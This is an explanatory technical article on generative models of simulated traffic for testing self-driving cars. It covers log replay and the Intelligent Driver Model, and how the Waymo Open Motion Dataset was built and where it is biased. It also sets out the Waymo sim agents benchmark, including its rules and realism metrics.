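# Generative models of multi-agent traffic and their evaluation on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset

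## Why self-driving cars are tested among simulated road users

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a car that software drives. Developers test each new version of the software on the road and in simulation, where it drives a virtual car among cars, cyclists and pedestrians that other programs control. Researchers call these simulated road users sim agents. Many sim agents now come from generative models, which learn from recordings of real traffic how groups of road users move and then generate new, similar movements. Most public research uses recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which the AV company Waymo released in 2021, to train these models. Researchers rank the models in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a benchmark Waymo opened in 2023 that scores simulated traffic for realism. Developers want the traffic to be realistic, but they also want to learn from it how safe the AV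 is.

Road testing alone is too slow to demonstrate that autonomous vehicles (AVs) are reliable. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) estimated that AVs would have to drive hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. They estimated that the test fleets of the time would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive that far. Fleets have since grown. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports more than 200 million miles on the road and tens of billions in simulation. But many successive versions of the software drove those road miles, and a new release starts with none of its own.

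Simulation also lets engineers test different software versions in exactly the same situation. This never happens on a real road, as Bergamini, Ye and colleagues (2021) point out in *SimNet*, which presents a simulator from Lyft's former self-driving division. Engineers can also rerun a situation and change what the AV did. Waymo (2026), for example, describes rerunning a drive in which its car yielded, to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead.

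Conversely, suppose that a recorded AV drove through a junction at 10 m/s (36 km/h) without incident, with another car 20 metres behind it. New software, put into the same scene, brakes to 5 m/s, perhaps because of a pedestrian near the kerb. Whether this is an improvement depends partly on how the driver behind would react, which the recording doesn't show because the AV didn't brake in it.

### Three ways to move the car behind

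The simplest method is log replay, in which the other tracked road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the autonomous vehicle (AV) does. Suppose the AV is travelling at 5 m/s and a replayed car 20 metres behind it is travelling at 10 m/s. The replayed car does not slow down, so the gap shrinks by 5 metres every second and the car hits the back of the AV after four seconds.

This happens often. Bergamini and colleagues tested one planner (the part of the AV's software that chooses its path) under log replay and among learned sim agents, and counted 60 rear collisions in the first test and 2 in the second. Not all of the 60 were false alarms, since in some the planner had failed to set off at a green light. Among learned agents, the car behind stopped for it, and the failure was counted instead as excessive passiveness, cases of which rose from 32 to 124. That rise is larger than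 the drop in collisions, and the researchers found that the planner would not start at a junction while the cars around it stood still. Log replay had hidden this defect because the neighbouring cars always moved off on schedule, which prompted the planner to start.

More recent results from *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) support this. *AETHER* ran four planners that steer from sensor data through reconstructed scenes. Under log replay, 39 to 47 percent of the runs ended in a collision, mostly through no fault of the planner. Collisions that the planner did not cause occurred in 195 of 656 runs, but in only 9 when the surrounding cars could brake. Nearly all of the 195 were rear-end collisions, and only 6 percent followed hard braking by the AV, so driving somewhat slower than the recorded car is enough to cause one. According to the abstract, replay also under-counts the collisions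 that planners do cause, but the evidence for this is weaker. The count rose from 113 under replay to 139 when the surrounding cars could brake, and the difference could be chance.

A rule-based follower at least reacts. The standard rule is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, published in 2000 to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It sets a car's acceleration from its own speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the car in front, and the speed $\Delta v$ at which it is closing that gap:

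$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v_0$ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, and $s^*$ is the desired gap to the car ahead. This gap combines a standstill distance $s_0$, a time headway $T$ (1.6 seconds in the paper), and a term that grows when the car is closing in. The constants $a$ and $b$ are a normal acceleration (0.73 m/s²) and a comfortable braking rate (1.67 m/s²).

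With those values, a $v_0$ of 50 km/h and an $s_0$ of 2 metres, the follower in the example has a desired gap of 18 metres while both cars do 10 m/s. It is 20 metres back, so it holds its speed almost exactly. Once the AV has slowed to 5 m/s, with the follower still 20 metres back, the desired gap rises to about 41 metres and the follower brakes at about 2.5 m/s². The formula includes no reaction time or inattention, and Treiber and colleagues list its freedom from accidents among its advantages.

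Cars simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) brake for whatever is in front of them. This is useful for studying traffic jams but a problem for testing an autonomous vehicle (AV), because the AV can do almost anything in front of such a car without causing a collision. In *Waymax*, a simulator from Waymo, Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023) trained a planner by trial and error among IDM cars. It collided in 6.5 percent of scenes when tested among IDM cars, and in 25.15 percent under log replay, where the other cars repeat their recorded movements and don't react to the AV. Replay causes some false collisions, but they can't explain the whole gap, because a planner trained under replay collided in only 8.67 percent of scenes in the same replay test. Fu and colleagues think the first planner came to rely on IDM cars stopping for it, and so had little reason to learn to avoid collisions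 itself.

However, IDM cars yield too readily only to what is directly ahead. IDM controls speed along a fixed path and ignores anything beside it. In the examples from *nuPlan-R* (2025), a planning benchmark with learned traffic, IDM cars never swerve a little to make room or change lanes, and at one junction an IDM car always forces its way through where a person would have given way. IDM does not cover pedestrians or cyclists. The older nuPlan benchmark, described in *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024), replays their logged movements even when its cars are reactive.

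A learned sim agent following the AV should usually brake, after a human-like delay and about as hard as people do, but it should sometimes pull out and overtake, and occasionally brake too late. Waymo's *Simulation City* (2021) illustrates this with a tailgater at an intersection. A tailgater picked at random will probably stop in time, but the developer also has to know what the AV does when the driver behind is distracted. Covering both cases takes many runs of the simulation (rollouts) from the same starting point, with each outcome occurring about as often as it would on the road.

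Training on human data does not guarantee any of it. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) includes a case much like the junction, in which the AV merges earlier than it did in the log and the car behind has to yield. One of the learned models tested slowed the rear car in time, while another kept it near its recorded path and ran it into the AV. Learned agents can also overreact. In *Making the World React Realistically* (2026), vehicles in an existing learned simulator reacted about twice as hard as the recorded ones, at a median of 4.7 m/s² against 2.3. Learned agents are also harder to inspect than a formula, as the survey *Adversarial and Reactive Traffic Agents for Realistic Driving Simulation* (Ransiek, Reis and Sax, 2024) notes, so it is difficult to work out why a simulated driver acted as it did. Researchers have not settled on one kind of traffic, and some run the same planner through all three,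 as in *Driving is a Game* (2025).

### Drift from the log, and the closed loop

Replaying the follower's recorded motion becomes a problem when the AV departs from its own. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) defines this drift, also called "pose divergence" or "simulation drift", as the deviation between what the AV did in the log and what it does in simulation, whether in position, heading, speed or acceleration. In the example, drift in position grows by 5 metres a second once the AV has slowed. With no drift, replay is perfect by definition. When Bergamini and colleagues measured distance from the recorded positions, log replay had an error of zero, and their best learned model was off by 2.99 metres after five seconds. But when they put a stationary car in front of a moving one, the learned traffic avoided a collision in 97 percent of scenes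 and log replay in none.

In an open-loop test, the planner or model outputs a whole future at once and the tester compares it with the log, so the test leaves out drift. Software that brakes at the junction scores lower for departing from the recorded path, but its braking cannot cause a collision in the test. A closed-loop simulation advances in small steps, each starting from the results of the last. The AV brakes a little, the follower's model receives the new scene and responds, and the AV's software receives that response.

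Waymo calls replaying recorded data open-loop simulation, whereas Karnchanachari and colleagues use "closed-loop" for a test with log-replay traffic, in which the AV's actions take effect but the other road users don't react to them. Both terms make sense, because the loop is closed only for the AV.

### Joint futures

A generative model represents a probability distribution, and each run draws a sample from it rather than giving a single best guess. For traffic, the sample should be a joint future, meaning the movements of all the road users in a scene together. Predicting each road user separately and combining the results causes an error that is easy to miss.

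When two cars approach a merge with room for one at a time, each might go first half the time. A model that predicts each car separately would correctly give each a 50 percent chance of going and a 50 percent chance of waiting. But sampling the two predictions independently makes both cars go and collide in a quarter of the samples, and makes both wait for no reason in another quarter. These two outcomes make up half of the simulated futures but almost never happen in reality.

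The survey *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) distinguishes separate (or "marginal") prediction, which models the future of $n$ road users as a product, $p(s_1)\,p(s_2)\cdots p(s_n)$, from joint prediction, which models $p(s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_n)$. The product cannot represent A going only if B waits. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which introduced the Waymo dataset, gives this reason for labelling interacting road users, since predicting individual motion is not sufficient in merges and unprotected turns.

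Predicting each car separately and picking out the realistic combinations afterwards is possible but awkward. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (Konstantinidis, Dallari Guerreiro et al., 2025) describes the simplest method, which multiplies the confidences of the cars' separate predictions and keeps the highest-scoring combinations. With six possible futures for each of eight cars, there are about 1.7 million combinations. The method also doesn't help at the merge, where "both go" gets the same score as "A goes, B waits". *Scene Transformer* (2021), which presents an early joint model, points out that most combinations of separate predictions make no sense together, so a joint model has far fewer realistic futures to cover than the number of combinations suggests.

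Closed-loop simulation is another way to make the cars' movements compatible. Bergamini and colleagues sample each car's next move independently, but only one step ahead and based on where everyone was a moment ago. Both cars may start into the gap in the same step, but at the next step each car's model receives the other's movement as input, and one of them can back off. If the model has learned to react, the cars can coordinate by repeatedly responding to each other, as people do.

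### Forecasting, planning and simulation

All three tasks produce future movements, and researchers often reuse the same neural networks for them, but the tasks serve different purposes. The comparison below follows Montali and colleagues.

| Task | Output | Aim | Usual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Possible paths of surrounding road users | Accuracy, and coverage of the different things they might do | Open loop |
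| Planning | One path, or control commands, for the AV | Safety, comfort and progress | Closed loop |
| Simulation | The whole scene, step by step | The same distribution of behaviour as in real traffic | Closed loop |

At the junction, the self-driving car's forecaster predicts what the car behind might do, its planner decides to brake, and the simulator determines how that car moves. Sim agents should occasionally cause crashes because people do, whereas a planner should never cause one. A lack of collisions does not by itself make simulated traffic realistic. Montali and colleagues observe that agents that never move can reduce the collision rate to zero.

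### Two meanings of "good" traffic

The table's last row gives one definition of good traffic, that it matches human behaviour. Waymo's challenge page, *Sim Agents*, defines a simulator as realistic when its distribution of driving scenarios is the same as the real one. The realism score is meant to estimate how closely the two distributions match, using recordings that each contain only one of the possible futures.

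The other definition is that the traffic leads to the correct verdict on the AV. For Bergamini and colleagues, a good simulation reports few failures that would not happen on the road and misses few that would. This is also sometimes called "realism". Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) says that the AV company Waabi reports a 99.7 percent "realism score", which reflects how closely its vehicle's driving in simulation matches its driving in the real world. The score measures the AV's behaviour, and the traffic's only indirectly. The AV safety researcher Philip Koopman was not reassured by the general approach, and asked Axios where the ground truth is when one AI tests another.

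A simulator that matched human behaviour perfectly, including in situations that the log never contained, would correctly show how the AV copes with traffic, but a close match does not guarantee this. Suppose that one in a thousand real drivers following the AV is looking at a phone and hits it when it brakes, and that a simulator reproduces every driver correctly except that one. The simulator departs from reality in only 0.1 percent of rollouts, but its estimate of the rear-end crash rate is zero.

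Unrealistic traffic can still be good enough for comparing planners. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the four planners ranked in the same order under log replay as among reactive cars, even though there were 195 blameless collisions in one test and 9 in the other. Planners next to each other in the ranking were too close to separate. Such a ranking might be enough for a developer who only has to choose between two releases. Estimating how often the car will crash requires accurate collision counts, and Li and colleagues have not tested whether even their reactive traffic matches real driving.

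## What the Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD) consists of 103,354 recordings of traffic around Waymo's cars in San Francisco, Mountain View, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Seattle and Detroit. Each lasts 20 seconds, for a total of 574 hours. Waymo chose them from a far larger collection because road users in them interact. This selection makes the data good for training models of interaction but a poor guide to how often anything happens on the road.

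### Searching for interactions

Most driving is uneventful. When Waymo released the dataset in March 2021, it explained that uneventful driving is uninformative for building systems that predict what could happen in unusual situations. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* describes how Scott Ettinger and colleagues at Waymo and Google therefore searched a larger collection of driving data for pairs of road users who affect each other.

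They first wrote conditions by hand, for example that one road user changed lanes at a certain time, or that two crossed paths within a certain number of seconds, and then combined these conditions into database queries. A query for unprotected left turns, in which a driver turns across oncoming traffic without a green arrow, might select cases where a car turns left and an oncoming car reaches the same spot two seconds later. Other queries covered merges, lane changes, turns at intersections, vehicles meeting pedestrians or cyclists, close proximity and high accelerations. In each 20-second recording, the interaction happens close to the ten-second mark, and a label identifies the two road users involved.

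To check how strongly road users in the data interact, Ettinger and colleagues trained a model to predict what one road user, B, would do, with and without knowing what another, A, did. They measured how much this knowledge changed the prediction using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The divergence exceeded 10 for 73 percent of pairs in the validation data built around the labelled interactions, compared with 48 percent in the ordinary validation data. The search for interactions evidently worked, but the test can't distinguish influence from a shared cause. If A stops at a red light, B in the next lane probably stops too, so A's future helps to predict B's even if neither driver reacts to the other.

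### From sensor readings to tracks

Waymo's cars record their surroundings with cameras and with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A traffic model requires simpler data, namely tracks that give each road user's position at every moment. Labelling 574 hours by hand would have cost too much. The car's own perception software produces tracks, but they are noisier because it has to work in real time and can use only past readings.

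Ettinger and colleagues used an offboard system instead, which runs after the drive on much larger computers. It works in three steps:

1. A detector proposes a three-dimensional box around each object in each lidar frame.
2. A tracker links the boxes that belong to the same object.
3. A refinement network takes all of an object's boxes and lidar points, from the whole track, and outputs a corrected box for each frame.

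The last step uses future frames as well as past ones. If a van hides half of a car at first, this step can use later frames that show the whole car to correct the size and position of the earlier boxes.

The researchers compared the system with human labellers on five recordings from another Waymo dataset, which three additional people had relabelled. The system's errors in box position were about as large as the labellers' own, and a baseline onboard-style detector did much worse. Five recordings are a small sample, and position is only part of what a traffic model learns. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) object in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* that smoothing a track over past and future frames also flattens sudden changes, such as abrupt braking or the delay before a driver sets off at a green light. This flattening could not be detected from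 a position error of a few centimetres.

### From segments to windows

Ettinger and colleagues put 70 percent of the 20-second segments into a training set and 15 percent each into validation and test sets. They assigned segments by recording date and car, so everything that one car recorded on one day is in the same set. This prevents a model from being trained on the first half of a car's recording of a traffic jam and tested on the second half. The same junction can still appear in both the training and test sets, because another Waymo car, or the same car on another day, may have driven through it.

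The researchers then cut the segments into windows of 9.1 seconds. At ten steps a second, each window has 91 steps, of which ten are history, one is the present and 80 are the future. Training windows start 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10 seconds into a segment, and validation and test windows start at 0, 5 and 10 seconds. Montali and colleagues report 486,995 windows for training, 44,097 for validation and 44,920 for testing. Waymo keeps the future steps of the test windows secret.

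The half a million training scenes are overlapping windows that together last about 1,230 hours, cut from roughly 400 hours of driving. Six of the seven training windows in each segment include the ten-second mark, where the interaction happens, while only one includes the first second. This gives the interactions even more weight than the search already gave them.

### What one record holds

Each window is one record. According to the format description on Waymo's *Motion* page, it lists the tracked road users and labels each as a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist. For every tenth of a second, it gives each road user's heading and velocity, and the centre, length, width and height of its bounding box. A validity flag shows whether a measurement exists at that step, since the road user may be hidden or out of range. Some road users have no valid measurement in the first second and appear only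 later, so a model given only the first second has no information about them.

The map consists of lines and polygons for lane centres, lane boundaries, road edges, crosswalks, speed bumps and stop signs. The record also includes the state of each traffic signal at each time step and the lanes it controls.

One track belongs to the Waymo car itself. Sometimes a person was driving it and sometimes the software, and the record doesn't show which. Waymo's *FAQ* gives this as the reason the data can't support conclusions about how any real vehicle performs. A model trained to imitate every track therefore learns partly from people and partly from Waymo's software as it was before 2021.

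Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* that 71.7 percent of traffic signal states are missing or unknown, mainly because the car's cameras capture only the lights that face it. About 68 percent of the training and validation windows include an intersection with signals, so the gaps affect most of the dataset. They may help explain why Ettinger and colleagues, in the original paper, gained little from adding signal states to a forecasting model that already used the map and the interactions between road users. The model's average error for vehicles fell only from 1.36 to 1.34 metres.

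The format omits other details. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2023) point out in *WOMD-LiDAR* that a pedestrian is a box, without posture or direction of gaze, and that a person on a scooter fits none of the three types well. The records also contain no traffic cones or barriers, according to *ScenarioNet* (2023), a platform that converts several driving datasets to a common format. When a recorded driver steers around roadworks, the data therefore doesn't show what the driver is avoiding.

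Waymo left the raw sensor data out of the first release because it would have taken up hundreds of terabytes. In March 2023 it added lidar for the first second of each window, which Chen and colleagues compressed to about 2.3 terabytes. The lidar slightly improved their forecasting model for vehicles and pedestrians, but not consistently for cyclists. In March 2024 Waymo added camera data as numerical summaries instead of images, and a release in October 2024 improved the timing of the traffic signals. Zhang and colleagues note that the dataset has used the same 103,354 recordings since 2021.

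### Size and composition

The table compares WOMD with the main competing datasets of 2021. The figures come from Ettinger and colleagues, except INTERACTION's road length, which comes from Chen and colleagues.

| Dataset | Hours | Distinct road | Cities | Seconds to predict | Types of road user to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft Level 5 | 1,118 | 10 km | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Argoverse | 320 | 290 km | 2 | 3 | 1 |
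| INTERACTION | 16.5 | 2 km | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| nuScenes | 5.5 | not given | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| WOMD | 574 | 1,750 km | 6 | 8 | 3 |

Lyft's dataset had almost twice as many hours as WOMD, but they all came from the same 10 kilometres of road. INTERACTION also focused on interactions, but it was small and covered only a few busy places chosen by hand. WOMD contains interactions found by searching recordings from a wide range of streets. The later Argoverse 2 has more hours and covers more road than WOMD, with 763 hours from 2,220 kilometres by Chen and colleagues' figures.

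In WOMD, 46 percent of scenes have more than 32 road users and 11 percent have more than 64. Every scene has a vehicle, 57 percent have at least one pedestrian, and 16 percent have at least one cyclist. In the validation data built around labelled interactions, 77.5 percent of the pairs are two vehicles, 14.9 percent include a pedestrian and 7.6 percent include a cyclist, so a model has far fewer examples of drivers interacting with cyclists than with other drivers.

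### Predicting two road users together

Waymo opened two forecasting contests along with the dataset. In the motion prediction task, a model receives one second of history and the map, and predicts the next eight seconds for up to eight road users, each scored separately. In the interaction prediction task, the model predicts only the two labelled road users, and must do so jointly. It may output up to six joint futures, each with a path for each road user and a confidence value.

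Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* page defines the metrics. Suppose cars A and B approach a merge at 10 m/s, and in the recording A goes first while B waits.

**Joint minADE** is the average distance between the recorded paths and the closest joint future. With $M$ road users (here two) and $T$ time steps, where $\hat s_j^{\,t}$ is the recorded position of road user $j$ at step $t$ and $s_j^{\,i,t}$ is its position in joint future $i$:

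$$\text{minADE} = \min_i \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\lVert \hat s_j^{\,t} - s_j^{\,i,t} \right\rVert$$

Suppose a model predicts two futures for cars A and B. In the first, both cars go, and the average error is 1 metre for A and 10 metres for B. In the second, both wait, and the average error is 12 metres for A and 2 metres for B. If the cars are scored separately, their best errors are 1 and 2 metres, which average 1.5 metres. The joint metric takes both errors from the same future, so the best result is 5.5 metres, from the first future. The model gets no credit for predicting A correctly in one future and B correctly in another that contradicts it.

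**Miss rate** is the share of pairs for which no submitted future is close enough. Eight seconds ahead, each fast-moving car has to be within 3 metres sideways and 6 metres lengthwise of its recorded position. The limits are tighter at three and five seconds, and they shrink by up to half for slower road users. For cars that start at 10 m/s, the eight-second limits are about 2.8 and 5.7 metres. A third future in which A goes first and B waits is a match if, after eight seconds, A is 2 metres too far forward and B is 4 metres too far back. If B is 7 metres too far back, the future fails, however accurate A's path is.

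**Overlap rate** uses only the model's highest-confidence future. It is the share of pairs in which either car's box overlaps the other's or that of any other road user visible at the start. For example, a pair counts as an overlap if "both go" has the highest confidence and the boxes meet at the merge. The other road users stay on their recorded paths, as in log replay, so some overlaps occur only because they cannot react.

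**Mean average precision** (mAP) also takes the confidence values into account. In Waymo's worked example, a model submits four futures with confidences of 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the second matches the recording. At each point in this list, precision is the share of futures so far that match, and recall is the share of pairs matched so far. Both are zero after the first future. After the second, precision is 50 percent and recall is 100 percent. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 0.5 here. If the matching future had been first in the list, average precision would have been 1, but minADE would be the same.

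The real calculation groups many pairs by the shape of the first road user's recorded path, pools the pairs within each group, and averages the results over eight shapes, so rare U-turns count as much as driving straight. Ordinary mAP counts a second matching predicted future for the same pair as an error, while the softer version used on the current leaderboard ignores the extra match.

In an early test by Ettinger and colleagues, training a simple model on both road users together, instead of on each alone, reduced its joint minADE for vehicles from 4.16 to 3.81 metres at eight seconds. It made no difference at three seconds, perhaps because two cars need time to affect each other's paths.

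These metrics compare a few predictions with the one future that happened, so none of them measures whether a simulator produces less likely futures at the right rate.

### Why it became the standard

Researchers who simulate traffic had practical reasons to choose WOMD. *Versatile Behavior Diffusion for Generalized Traffic Agent Simulation* (2024), which presents a generative traffic model, explains that it uses WOMD instead of nuScenes or Argoverse because those datasets serve mainly perception and short-term prediction, and neither has a standard closed-loop test. WOMD works with the Waymax simulator, which runs every road user in a scene for eight seconds. Researchers can also use WOMD for several problems because it includes labelled pairs, signal states, and tracks for pedestrians and cyclists.

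The hidden test set also matters because it lets researchers compare results without trusting each other's evaluations. Waymo limits each team to a few test submissions a month, which makes it harder to tune a model to the test. Waymo's *Challenges* page announces no formal contests for 2026, but the leaderboards are still open. Zhang and colleagues note that two competing datasets, Lyft's and Argoverse, no longer receive updates.

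The data is free, but only for non-commercial use. Waymo's licence allows research, teaching, scientific publication and personal experiments. It forbids using the data, or a model trained on it, in operating a vehicle, in a system that serves customers, or for other mainly commercial purposes. A competitor would seem to need Waymo's permission to test a commercial AV among sim agents trained on WOMD. It could presumably train the same type of model on its own recordings, but the public benchmark result would not be for the model used in its safety tests.

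### Frequencies in the data and on the road

The search for interactions changed how often each situation appears in the dataset. If a situation $x$ makes up a share $p(x)$ of ordinary driving, and the search keeps it with probability $q(x)$, its share of the dataset is proportional to $p(x)\,q(x)$. Suppose one in a hundred 20-second stretches of driving includes a left turn in front of an oncoming car, and the search is 50 times as likely to keep such a stretch as any other. Stretches with these turns would then make up about a third of the dataset. Researchers could correct for this if they knew the selection rates, but Ettinger and colleagues don't give them. They describe the original collection only as orders of magnitude larger than the dataset.

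Sim agents have to learn how people behave in a given situation, and the search can bias what they learn because some queries selected scenes by what the road users did after the scene began. For example, when an AV brakes, most drivers following it slow down gently and a few brake hard. A query for high accelerations may pick out the hard braking and leave the rest, and a model trained on the result would overestimate how often people brake hard. The bias should be strongest for the labelled pair and weaker for the dozens of other road users who happened to be nearby. Selecting scenes only by how they began would avoid this bias. It would still change how often each situation appears in the dataset, but a developer can find out elsewhere how often the situation arises.

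*Symphony* (Igl, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a paper by Waymo researchers, tested learned traffic on WOMD, which was mined for interactions, and on a private Waymo dataset that was not. Replaying the recordings produced collisions in 3.04 percent of the WOMD segments and 0.99 percent of the private ones. Many of these may not be real crashes, since perception errors and boxes larger than the vehicles inside them also produce overlaps. A basic imitation model also collided more often on WOMD, in 24.65 percent of segments against 16.65 percent on the private data. A collision rate measured on WOMD therefore can't stand in for the rate in ordinary driving, even if the simulated drivers are realistic.

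Zhang and colleagues found that WOMD had too few abrupt decelerations and short gaps between vehicles, even though the search looked for hard braking. They compared WOMD with driverless robotaxis and surrounding traffic that they had filmed from a helicopter in Phoenix in January 2023. Five of the 38 Phoenix recordings of a vehicle braking to a stop behind another were very improbable under a model built from WOMD. In a separate comparison with an older study of three US intersections, the second car in a queue crossed the line 2.89 seconds after the first in WOMD, compared with 2.31 seconds in the older study.

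The Phoenix sample is small, and Zhang and colleagues say that newer robotaxi software, different streets and different sensors could explain part of the gap. Smoothing of the tracks is only one possible cause. The search may also have contributed to the slow queues, if it disproportionately selected junctions where a pedestrian or a turning car was in the way. So assuming that everything dramatic is over-represented would not correct the frequencies.

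The benchmark doesn't reveal these distortions, because the test windows come from the same search and labelling system as the training windows. A model that exactly reproduces the frequencies in the mined data will match the test data better than one that reproduces the frequencies of ordinary traffic.

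## The sim agents benchmark: its task and its realism score

Entrants in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC) receive one second of recorded traffic and simulate the next eight seconds 32 times. The realism score estimates from those 32 simulations how probable the recorded future was. Waymo opened the challenge in March 2023 on the hidden test windows of WOMD, and Montali and colleagues present it as the first public challenge for this task. Waymo has revised the scoring several times since, so scores from different years are hard to compare.

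### What entrants submit

For each scene, a model receives the map, the traffic signals, and 11 time steps of tracks covering the past second and the present moment. It simulates the next eight seconds, in 80 steps, for every vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist with a valid measurement at the present moment. A scene can have up to 128 of these road users, always including the AV. The entrant submits 32 futures per scene, each giving the centre of every road user's bounding box and its heading at every step. A scene with 128 road users therefore requires 327,680 positions, each with a heading.

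The simulated futures must be joint, but Waymo prescribes no physical model of motion, partly because cars and pedestrians move so differently. The rules therefore allow a simulated car to slide sideways.

Montali and colleagues left out several things that a working simulator needs. Every box keeps the size it had at the last step of history, although box sizes in the recordings change over time. The simulation excludes traffic signals and sensor readings. Entrants also do not have to simulate road users who first appear during the simulation, such as a cyclist who comes out from behind a van after three seconds, and the evaluation removes these road users from the recording before scoring. Montali and colleagues acknowledge that a planner must be cautious near places where someone could emerge, but traffic that only meets the benchmark's requirements can't test this caution.

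### Keeping the AV separate from the traffic

A single model could move the AV and everyone else together, and its futures might look realistic. It would be of little use to a developer, who needs to replace the AV's software and leave the traffic model as it is. Waymo therefore requires entrants to split their simulation into two parts:

$$p(S^{\text{AV}}_{1:T},\,S^{\text{world}}_{1:T}\mid c)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_{\text{AV}}\left(S^{\text{AV}}_t\mid s_{<t},\,c\right)\,p\left(S^{\text{world}}_t\mid s_{<t},\,c\right)$$

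Here $c$ is the information available at the start, such as the map, and $s_{<t}$ is the positions of all agents, including the AV, before step $t$. The policy $\pi_{\text{AV}}$ moves the AV, and the second factor, the world model, moves the other agents. Each depends on the full history but not on the other's move in the current step. In principle, a developer could then replace $\pi_{\text{AV}}$ with a new release of the AV's software.

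Entrants in the benchmark supply the models that control both the AV and the other road users. The benchmark scores the AV like any other road user, by how well its simulated movements match what Waymo's car did in the recording.

Montali and colleagues give an example of a valid procedure and an invalid one. In the valid procedure, the AV's policy computes the AV's next position from the scene so far, and the other road users' policies do the same for them. The program adds all the new positions to the scene before the next step begins. In the invalid procedure, the AV's policy outputs all 80 steps at once from the initial history, and the other policies then do the same.

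If the AV brakes two seconds into the simulation, the model of the driver behind receives the AV's new position a tenth of a second later in the valid procedure and can respond. In the invalid procedure, the model receives only the initial second, so unless it predicted that the AV would brake, the car behind drives on as it would in log replay.

One of the 2023 entries, Collision Avoidance Detour (CAD), broke the rule in a less obvious way. It predicted complete paths for all agents and, if any of them collided, resampled all the paths, up to a maximum number of attempts. Montali and colleagues point out that this can remove collisions that the AV caused, which makes the AV look safer than it is.

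Waymo can't detect such violations from the submissions, because entrants upload trajectories rather than software. This makes it easier to take part, since entrants don't have to package a model to run on Waymo's server. Requiring software would not fully solve the problem, because a program could make a plan at the first step, store it, and return one piece of it at each later call. Waymo's staff therefore checked the teams' reports by hand in 2023, and extended the checks to code and discussions with the teams in 2024. Montali and colleagues write that the leaderboards exclude entries that break the rules, but three of the outside entries in their results break at least one rule.

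The timing rules have also loosened. In 2023 a model had to receive the updated scene ten times a second. The 2024 rules allowed as few as one model call a second, with interpolation between calls. A car simulated at that rate can take up to a second to respond to the AV's braking, and at 10 m/s it travels 10 metres in that time.

### Why the score uses simple features

Nobody knows the real distribution of driving scenarios that sim agents are supposed to match, but each recording is one sample from it. For Montali and colleagues, the ideal score would therefore be the average negative log-likelihood of the recordings:

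$$\text{NLL}^*=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal D|}\log q\left(o_{\geq 1,i}\mid o_{<1,i}\right)$$

Here, $q$ is the probability density the simulator gives to the recorded future $o_{\geq 1,i}$ of scene $i$, given its history $o_{<1,i}$, and $\mathcal D$ is the set of scenes. A lower value is better. If the real driver goes first at a merge in 70 percent of such scenes, the simulator with the best average over many scenes also gives "goes first" a probability of 70 percent. With many scenes, a single recording of each is therefore enough in theory.

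A complete future consists of thousands of numbers, and 32 samples are far too few to estimate a probability density over all of them. Many models also cannot calculate how probable a given future is, even though they can generate futures. Montali and colleagues therefore reduce each future to a few features and estimate the probability of each feature separately from the 32 samples.

The score used nine features in 2023, and Waymo added the traffic-light feature in 2025. The table lists each feature's weight in the final score.

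| Feature | Definition | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear speed | Distance moved in one step, divided by the step's duration | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Linear acceleration | Change in speed from one step to the next | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Angular speed | Change in heading from one step to the next | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Angular acceleration | Change in angular speed | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
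| Distance to nearest object | Gap to the closest other road user, negative if they overlap | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Collision | Whether the road user hits another at any time | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | Seconds until it would hit the road user it is following, if both kept their speeds | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Distance to road edge | Distance to the nearest edge of the road | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
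| Off-road | Whether the road user leaves the road at any time | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Traffic-light violation | Whether a vehicle passes a red light | – | – | 0.05 |

*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) lists the 2025 weights. The 2023 and 2024 weights can be calculated from published results, as explained below.

### Features that change over time

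For a feature such as speed, the evaluation divides the range of possible values into bins and counts how many simulated values fall into each. It does this separately for each road user. If $n(k)$ simulated values fall into bin $k$, the estimated probability of that bin is

$$\hat P(k)=\frac{n(k)+\epsilon}{\sum_{k'}\left(n(k')+\epsilon\right)}$$

The pseudocount $\epsilon$ is a small number added to every bin, which Montali and colleagues set at 0.1. Without it, an empty bin would have a probability of zero. A single recorded value in that bin would then have a log-likelihood of minus infinity, which would reduce the feature's likelihood for the whole scene to zero.

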